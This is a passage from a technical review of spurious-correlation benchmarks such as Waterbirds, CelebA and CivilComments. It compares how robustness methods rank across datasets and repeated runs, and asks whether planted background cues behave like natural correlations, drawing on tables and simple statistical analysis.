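| CheXpert | 71.82 | 74.21 | 73.95 |
| Citybirds | 89.46 | 88.16 | 88.52 |
| Colored MNIST | 70.83 | 70.99 | 71.09 |
| MetaShift | 75.90 | 80.00 | 72.31 |
| NICO++ | 33.33 | 35.56 | 35.56 |
| Waterbirds | 84.79 | 85.57 | 86.68 |
| Dollar Street | 58.65 | 58.81 | 59.25 |

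The nearest benchmark gives the best result on five of the eight datasets, counting a tie on NICO++. Most of the gains are tiny, such as 0.1 points on Colored MNIST, while the loss on MetaShift is 7.7 points. The nearest-benchmark rule averages 71.8% over the eight datasets, compared with 72.3% for resampling every time. This comparison slightly favours resampling, because the average used to choose it seems to include the dataset being tested. But the rule also has an advantage on Waterbirds, because the nearest benchmark is Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with different backgrounds. Few people with a new dataset will have a benchmark that similar to it.

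Resampling, reweighting, group DRO and retraining the classifier on balanced data all had high median scores and varied little across benchmarks. Starting with one of these seems safer than choosing a method by $K$.

### The same benchmark run twice

Bell and colleagues' own runs, which follow Yang and colleagues' procedure, provide another way to judge the disagreement. The table shows the method with the highest worst-group accuracy in each set of runs. CRT is the classifier retraining just mentioned, and the class-balanced and focal losses both give some examples more weight.

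| Benchmark | Best method, Yang and colleagues | Best method, Bell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Last-layer retraining, 91.0 | LISA, 87.0 |
| CelebA | Last-layer retraining, 90.4 | Last-layer retraining, 87.8 |
| CivilComments | LISA, 73.7 | Group DRO, 72.5 |
| MultiNLI | Group DRO, 76.0 | Group DRO, 75.6 |
| MetaShift | MMD, 85.9 | Resampling, 80.0 |
| ImageNetBG | Mixup, 82.4 | CRT, 78.2 |
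| NICO++ | CRT, 43.3 | Focal loss, 37.8 |
| CheXpert | Reweighted CRT, 76.0 | Class-balanced loss, 75.1 |

The two sets of runs have the same winner on only two of the eight benchmarks. On Waterbirds, last-layer retraining must have dropped at least four points in the second set, since it no longer beat LISA's 87.0%. Focal loss won on NICO++ in the second set, although it had been among the weaker methods in the first. The argument began with the observation that the best method on Waterbirds is nearly the worst on NICO++, but that method, last-layer retraining, did not win on Waterbirds when Bell and colleagues ran the experiment themselves.

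Noise of this kind limits how well two benchmarks can agree. If a benchmark's scores correlate at 0.7 between runs, its expected correlation with an equally noisy benchmark is at most 0.7, even if both measure exactly the same thing. Bell and colleagues do not report how well their scores for each benchmark correlate with the earlier scores, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement between Waterbirds and CelebA comes from real differences between the two benchmarks.

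The choice of metric can change a ranking even more. On CelebA, MMD ranks last of the 19 methods by worst-group accuracy but first by worst-class precision, at 90.1%. Worst-class precision here is the share of "blond" answers that are right. Reweighting reaches 89.7% worst-group accuracy, but only 63.2% of its "blond" answers are right. Yang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between the two metrics, so a ranking by worst-group accuracy partly rewards methods for giving the rarer answer more often.

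### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Bell and colleagues, but later work raises related doubts. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) audited datasets that test networks on data unlike their training data. In most of them, networks that were more accurate on familiar data were also more accurate on the new data. This pattern should not hold in a dataset that penalizes reliance on a spurious cue, because the cue would help on the familiar data and hurt on the new data. They conclude that most of these datasets do not test what researchers use them for. Bell and colleagues' first requirement has a similar purpose, and Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments all meet it.

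*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for rankings to differ. It argues that methods using group information do well when the spurious signal is simple and changes strongly between training and test data, as in Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds. Subtler changes that involve many features at once can remove that advantage. Its experiments on Colored MNIST also suggest that how well a benchmark separates methods depends on the amount of data. The best method that had to cope with the colours led ERM by 5.5 points with 500 training images and by 1.5 points with 2,000.

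Benchmarks also disagree in other fields. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares how 56 benchmarks rank AI models. Benchmarks for the same capability generally agreed, but benchmarks for refusal, safety detection and bias often had correlations near or below zero with others meant to measure the same thing. The comparison covers rankings of finished models rather than training methods, so it provides little evidence about Waterbirds in particular.

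Many papers still use the datasets that Bell and colleagues questioned. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) includes MultiNLI and MetaShift alongside the three main benchmarks. On Colored MNIST, it reports only methods with worst-group accuracy above 70%, which removes much of the spread in scores that makes the dataset useful for telling methods apart.

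Comparison tables can also create a ranking by combining scores from different laboratories. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports 91.4% for group DRO on Waterbirds and 87.6% for reweighting. The group DRO score matches the result of Sagawa and colleagues, and the reweighting score matches that of Idrissi and colleagues. When Idrissi and colleagues ran both methods, reweighting was ahead by half a point.

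Delzer and Bender avoid this problem by testing all five correction methods under the same conditions. They also keep the spurious correlation in the validation data, which leaves very few minority examples for tuning. Methods that use explanations of a network's decisions generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining. However, they applied group DRO to a network that had already learned the spurious cue, whereas researchers usually apply it from the start of training. They also found that the shortage of minority examples made tuning unreliable, so the ranking of the methods could change with a different draw of validation images.

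## Whether results resemble planted cues or natural data

The difficulty measure $K$ of Bell and colleagues does not separate planted cues from natural ones, as one might expect it to if the two affected networks differently. $K$ is 2.39 for CelebA, whose correlation is natural, and only 0.80 for the toy dataset Colored MNIST, with Waterbirds and CivilComments in between. It is more useful to compare toy data with natural data on four specific differences.

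| | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who set the correlation** | Its makers | Its makers | Nobody, but researchers chose the attribute | Nobody, but researchers chose the attribute |
| **Uncertainty about the label that the cue removes** | 39% | 69% | 14% | 2.4% |
| **Other cues that go with it** | None | Almost none | Hair length, makeup, beards | Topic, quoted insults, sarcasm |
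| **Label quality** | 25% flipped at random | Three species wrong, about 1.5% of images | No known definition of "blond" | A majority vote on an opinion |

The datasets rank differently on each row of the table. Waterbirds has a stronger cue than Colored MNIST, where colour agrees with the label in 85% of the training images. Colored MNIST has the noisiest labels, but the amount of noise is known exactly, so we can calculate that a model that read every digit correctly would score 75%. Nobody can calculate the equivalent figure for the blond hair labels in CelebA or the toxicity labels in CivilComments.

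Strong cues can also occur without being planted. Delzer and Bender include a medical dataset of 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, where the task is to tell primordial follicles from growing ones. Growing follicles tend to be larger, although size does not define the stage. By their counts, size alone correctly classifies 82% of the images and removes about 31% of the uncertainty about the label. The 31% is well above the figure for gender in CelebA but less than half the figure for the background in Waterbirds.

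### How far Waterbirds behaves like a toy

The dominant cue in Waterbirds is the background. Random pasting makes it independent of the bird within each class, and only 56 waterbirds break the pattern by appearing on land. Experimenters can therefore adjust the background as they would a cue in a toy dataset, and networks respond much as they do to toy data.

Hermann and colleagues tested models on both toy data and Waterbirds. In the toy data, models preferred the more available feature in lists of 100 numbers, just as they did in images of circles and squares. For Waterbirds, they sampled images so that the background predicted the label to varying degrees, and trained a ResNet-18 on each version. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in unusual surroundings fell much faster than it would for a statistically optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches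 of background or removing the background's colour raised that accuracy.

How much of this reliance is excessive depends on how well the optimal classifier can recognize the bird. Hermann and colleagues set the bird's predictivity at 99%. Suppose the classes are equally common, the background indicates the correct class 95% of the time, and the evidence from the bird is normally distributed. An optimal classifier that could identify 99% of birds from the bird alone would then be right about 95% of the time on birds against unusual backgrounds, compared with 73% for one that could identify only 94%. Some of the measured excess may therefore reflect the network's difficulty in recognizing birds, which fits the idea of availability, rather than an additional preference for backgrounds.

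*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) separates the two cues more directly by testing a trained model on 1,000 Waterbirds test images with either the bird or the scenery blanked out. With only the bird visible, average accuracy barely changed, from 84.7% to 84.1%, and worst-group accuracy rose from 70.5% to 78.1%. With only the scenery visible, average accuracy fell to 61.3% and worst-group accuracy to 30.3%.

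The scenery images seem to have kept some trace of the bird. Assuming the usual numbering of the groups, the model answered "landbird" for 90.6% of the land scenes from which a landbird had been removed, but for only 65.5% of those from which a waterbird had been removed. Because the birds were pasted at random, these rates should be equal if no trace remained. The masks came from the model's own segments, so they may have missed parts of the bird, and the shape of the blank area may also have revealed the type of bird.

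The 56 waterbirds on land and 184 landbirds on water have a large effect for so few images. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 74.9% with them and 33.4% without them. Standard Waterbirds is therefore a milder test than a toy dataset with a perfect correlation, where training does not penalize a network for ignoring the core feature.

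The same paper's method cuts out each bird, fills the gap it leaves and pastes the bird onto a random background. It reached a worst-group accuracy of about 92% without using any minority-group images. This is impressive, but the method reverses the procedure that created the spurious correlation. *Inference Dynamics* can likewise replace a land scene with a water scene while keeping the bird's position, size and edges fixed. There is no equally clean way to move the hair from a CelebA portrait onto a person of another gender.

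### Gaps that nobody planted

CelebA and CivilComments, however, produce large gaps without planted cues, so the gap in Waterbirds need not be an artefact of its construction. The ERM networks in *Just Train Twice* did 42 points worse on blond men than on blond women. They also wrongly flagged harmless comments that mentioned Black people about seven times as often as those that mentioned Christians.

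But rare labels, small groups and wrong labels could also produce such gaps. Rare labels alone cannot explain either gap, since each is between groups with the same label. When Delzer and Bender made a version of CelebA with classes of equal size, ERM's worst-group accuracy was still only 40.6%.

The test groups are small, but sampling error cannot explain the gaps either. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points for the blond men and less than one point for the harmless comments that mention Black people.

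A shortage of training examples is harder to rule out. Delzer and Bender's balanced version had eight blond men and 200 other men in training. Sagawa and colleagues' training set had 1,387 blond men, yet their network's worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, almost the same as Delzer and Bender's. The two networks differ in size, pretraining and class balance, so the match is partly luck. Still, it suggests that the ratio of blond to non-blond men, 1 to 25 in Delzer and Bender's data and 1 to 48 in Sagawa and colleagues', may matter more than the number of blond men.

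Results from *SpurLens* help with wrong labels. The researchers asked Qwen2-VL, a multimodal language model that takes images as well as text, whether the person in a CelebA photograph had blond hair. They did not train it on the task. It answered "yes" for 96.6% of the photographs labelled as blond men. It also answered "yes" for 18.3% of those labelled as non-blond men. If men wrongly labelled blond look like other non-blond men, the share $m$ of plain slips among the "blond men" satisfies

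$$m\le\frac{1-0.966}{1-0.183}\approx 4\%.$$

This limit is tighter than the 12.5% implied by group DRO's accuracy. It does not cover borderline hair colors, and it would be weaker evidence if Qwen2-VL had learned CelebA's labels from its training data. Still, mistakes at this rate could explain only a few of the 42 points.

### Shifted answers and harder examples

The rare group may also be harder to classify. If scenery is independent of the bird, a land background should push answers towards "landbird" without making birds harder to tell apart. A natural attribute can do both because it comes with other differences.

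The two effects can be separated roughly. For examples with the same value of the attribute, let $A_1$ be the accuracy on the common label and $A_2$ the accuracy on the rare one. If the classifier's scores are normally distributed with the same spread for both labels, then

$$S=\Phi^{-1}(A_1)+\Phi^{-1}(A_2),\qquad B=\tfrac12\left[\Phi^{-1}(A_1)-\Phi^{-1}(A_2)\right].$$

$S$ measures how well the classifier separates the labels, in standard deviations, and $B$ how far it leans towards the common label.

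| Classifier | Examples | $A_1$ | $A_2$ | $S$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on Waterbirds, Le and colleagues | Land background | 99.6% | 72.9% | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| | Water background | 86.5% | 96.5% | 2.9 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2-VL on CelebA, *SpurLens* | Men | 81.7% | 96.6% | 2.7 | −0.5 |
| | Women | 74.8% | 98.3% | 2.8 | −0.7 |
| ERM on CivilComments, *Just Train Twice* | Mentions of Christians | 96.3% | 57.4% | 2.0 | 0.8 |
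| | Mentions of Black people | 74.6% | 74.6% | 1.3 | 0.0 |

Waterbirds looks as a planted cue should. The scenery shifts the lean by 1.4 standard deviations and changes the separation much less.

In CelebA, Qwen2-VL separates blond from non-blond hair almost equally well on men and women. Short or shaded hair is therefore less likely to explain the low ERM scores on blond men, although a smaller network may classify such hair less accurately than Qwen2-VL. Together with the limit on label errors, this suggests that the low scores come from something the ERM networks learned from CelebA's proportions, possibly gender itself or a correlated feature such as hair length.

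When comments mention Black people, the ERM network is less inclined to answer "non-toxic" and also separates toxic comments from harmless ones less well. The first change alone would have raised the false-alarm rate from 3.7% to about 16%, and the lower separation accounts for the remaining nine points or so of the increase. Noisier ratings and the surrounding text could both lower separation, and training a network to ignore the word "Black" would change neither. The false alarms are the best evidence that the network relies on identities, but they are only partly due to the shift in its answers, and some of that shift follows real differences in how often the comments are toxic.

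### Artificial and natural cues of the same strength

Delzer and Bender come closest to a controlled comparison. They gave three other tasks the same two skews as their hair-colour data, and trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on every version. The symmetric versions skew the cue in both classes, and the asymmetric versions skew it in only one. The table gives the worst-group test accuracy of ordinary training, in per cent.

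| Task | Cue | Where the cue came from | Symmetric | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Background brightness | Generated | 1.8 | 12.0 |
| Smiling in CelebA | Opacity of a watermark | Added to photographs | 7.3 | 1.0 |
| Cancer in tissue samples | Colour cast from the hospital | Original images | 9.2 | 42.1 |
| Blond hair in CelebA | Gender | Original images | 38.2 | 40.6 |

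How easy a cue is to learn explains the symmetric results better than whether it is artificial or natural. In the two CelebA rows, the artificial watermark did far more harm than gender, a natural cue. But the colour cast in the tissue samples came from real differences between two hospitals, and in the symmetric version it misled the network almost as badly as the watermark did. The colour cast and the watermark are both easy to see, while gender is a more complex cue. The asymmetric results fit this explanation less well, since the colour cast and gender did similar harm there.

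The CelebA comparison has other weaknesses. Delzer and Bender changed the target along with the cue, and hair colour is probably easier to learn than a smile. A better test would train networks to recognize smiles twice, once with the watermark as the cue and once with gender. The network for the symmetric smiling task also fitted only 89.8% of its training images, whereas the hair-colour networks fitted all of theirs.

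The paper describes the symmetric hair-colour version as having mostly blond men and non-blond women, yet the network apparently did worst on blond men. All the worst-group scores for hair colour match whole numbers of correct answers out of 165, the size of the smallest test group, which was presumably blond men. Either the network did worst on a group that was common in its training data, or the symmetric version strengthened the usual correlation instead of reversing it.

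The experimenters created the skew in all four tasks. In the follicle dataset, they left the existing correlation unchanged, and worst-group accuracy was 48.1%, compared with 84.5% on average. The worst-group figure is imprecise because the test set has only about 150 images, but it shows a familiar gap in a medical dataset with a natural correlation.

### Measuring the shift from training to test data

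Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, distinguish two ways in which test data can differ from training data. Diversity shift means that the test data contains features that do not occur in training, such as a new style of drawing. Correlation shift means that the same features occur in both but go with different labels:

$$D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\int\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\sum_y\left|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)\right|dz.$$

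Here $p$ and $q$ are probabilities in the training and test data, $y$ is the label, and $z$ runs over features that occur in both but do not determine the label. Ye and colleagues estimate the integral using the features learned by a network they train to distinguish training examples from test examples.

Ye and colleagues report a correlation shift of 0.55 for Colored MNIST and 0.29 for CelebA, with almost no diversity shift in either. They built their CelebA subset to imitate Colored MNIST, so these results are not evidence that CelebA naturally resembles it.

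Waterbirds is not in their benchmark, but its group counts allow a rough calculation. With the background as the only feature, the formula gives 0.35. It gives 0.75 for Colored MNIST using colour alone, and about 0.02 for the standard CelebA benchmark using gender alone. The correlation in Waterbirds differs by design between the training and test sets. In CelebA it stays nearly the same, and it matters only because the chosen metric is worst-group accuracy.

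Invariant risk minimization (IRM) doubled ERM's accuracy on a planted cue but gave no clear benefit on two sets of photographs. IRM looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in several training sets. On Colored MNIST, where the cue is planted, IRM scored 60.2% and ERM 29.9%. On the CelebA subset, IRM scored 85.4% and ERM 87.2%. On NICO, a collection of animals and vehicles in different settings, IRM scored 73.3% and ERM 72.1%. These are average test accuracies, so they may hide differences between groups. The experiments also used different networks, a small one without pretraining for the digits and a pretrained ResNet-18 for CelebA.

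### Birds and objects in unaltered photographs

The most direct test for Waterbirds would be to train a network on the dataset and test it on ordinary photographs of gulls inland or warblers beside the sea. Such an experiment is hard to find. *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* (2023) does the reverse by training networks to name the species in the original CUB photographs and testing them on Waterbirds. This measures how well networks recognize birds when the background changes, but not what a network learns from the planted correlation.

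The WATERBIRD-EDIT dataset of Wang and colleagues uses the original photographs, which a multimodal model sorted by whether any water was visible. They then applied 500 edits in sequence, each correcting a model's answer about one bird, and tested the edited model on another photograph of each species. They compared fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights; LiveEdit, which adjusts its internal states; and their own method, VICE, which leaves the model unchanged and supplies stored corrections as examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

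| Group | Test photographs | Fine-tuning | LiveEdit | VICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird, water visible | 115 | 60.9 | 84.3 | 88.7 |
| Waterbird, no water | 93 | 80.6 | 84.9 | 94.6 |
| Landbird, water visible | 133 | 98.5 | 67.7 | 96.2 |
| Landbird, no water | 159 | 94.3 | 96.2 | 93.7 |

Overall accuracy exceeds worst-group accuracy by 24.3 points for fine-tuning, 16.1 for LiveEdit and 4.7 for VICE. But the fine-tuned model did worst on waterbirds on water backgrounds, the reverse of the usual pattern.

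The choice of photographs probably explains this. Wang and colleagues edited only answers that models had got wrong, and models seldom misclassify a waterbird beside water. Of the 125 edited photographs with visible water, only 18 had the answer "water", compared with 190 of the 375 without it. Visible water therefore predicted a landbird in the edits, and the fine-tuned model's errors followed that correlation. LiveEdit's errors went the other way, perhaps because it preserved more of the model's earlier associations with water. The results show that a background can influence a model even in unaltered photographs, but not how a classifier trained on ordinary bird photographs would behave, because the correlation behind the fine-tuning result arose by accident from how the photographs were selected.

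The test photographs also give some indication of real habitats. Water is visible in 55% of those labelled as waterbirds and 46% of those labelled as landbirds, compared with 95% and 5% in Waterbirds. The link between bird type and habitat is probably stronger among birds in general, because the photographs show species that models tend to get wrong and a few of the "waterbirds" are mislabelled songbirds. But they provide no evidence that 95% is typical.

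*SpurLens* tests three multimodal models on Waterbirds images without training them on the dataset. The prompt lists the kinds of bird that count as waterbirds, then asks whether the image contains one. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 94.6 | 81.4 | 64.0 | 96.0 |
| LLaVA | 59.3 | 13.2 | 77.4 | 99.8 |
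| Llama | 94.3 | 79.9 | 39.0 | 70.9 |

All three models tend to give the answer that matches the background. They were not trained on the 95/5 split, so this tendency must come from something else, such as the photographs and text they were trained on. The paper warns that pasted images look unlike ordinary photographs, which may itself cause errors.

The question also covers any waterbird in the background, so "yes" can be correct even when the benchmark counts it as wrong. This can only lower the scores for landbirds on water, which are the lowest for two of the models.

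The paper's main experiments use ordinary photographs. For each kind of object, GPT-4 suggests cues that often appear near it, and an object detector ranks photographs of the object by how clearly each cue is present. The researchers compare how often a model recognizes the object in the photographs at the two ends of the ranking, and keep the cue with the largest difference. On COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini recognized objects 88.0% of the time with the cue and 67.6% without it.

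Picking the largest of many differences produces a gap even when no cue matters. Random rankings gave an average gap of 10.6 points for GPT-4o-mini, so about half of its 20.4-point gap could be due to selection. For the three models in the table, the COCO gaps were 15 to 16 points, compared with 8 to 9 for random rankings. The true excess over random may be slightly smaller, because the random baseline is the largest of 16 gaps, while the cue gap was selected from up to 32. Objects without their usual surroundings may also be smaller or partly hidden.

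On Waterbirds, changing the background shifted the same models' accuracy by 13 to 46 points. The comparison is loose, since recognizing a fire hydrant is a different task from telling waterbirds from landbirds. Still, it suggests that the pasted images exaggerate a weakness these models also have, to a lesser degree, with natural photographs.

### Inferences that carry over

Waterbirds results indicate the direction of the effect in natural data, but not its size. A natural cue that is as easy to see as the background and nearly as reliable should mislead a network in the same way, as the hospitals' colour cast did. The size of the effect depends on the strength of the correlation and the number of counterexamples, both of which were design choices in Waterbirds. Conclusions about remedies need more caution, because methods that swap backgrounds depend on a clean division between object and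 background that many natural cues lack.

CelebA supports a more general claim about proportions. Nobody arranged its photographs, but a network trained on them can still become much worse at recognizing blond hair on men, because blond men are rare in them. This seems likely to hold for other natural attributes that are visible and unevenly distributed. CelebA isn't good evidence that networks prefer simple cues, since hair colour is probably at least as simple as gender. Delzer and Bender's contrast between gender and the watermark is better evidence for simplicity bias, but only if the difference remains when both cues are tested with the same target.

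CivilComments supports almost no inference about simplicity bias. The low scores on toxic comments mostly reflect the rarity of toxicity, and the false alarms result from both a shift in the network's answers and comments that are harder to judge. The false alarms are still a real problem for comment moderators, and they arose from comments that people actually wrote. Testing for simplicity bias would require changing the identity mentioned in real comments, asking people to rate the new versions, and checking whether the network's answers changed more than the ratings did.
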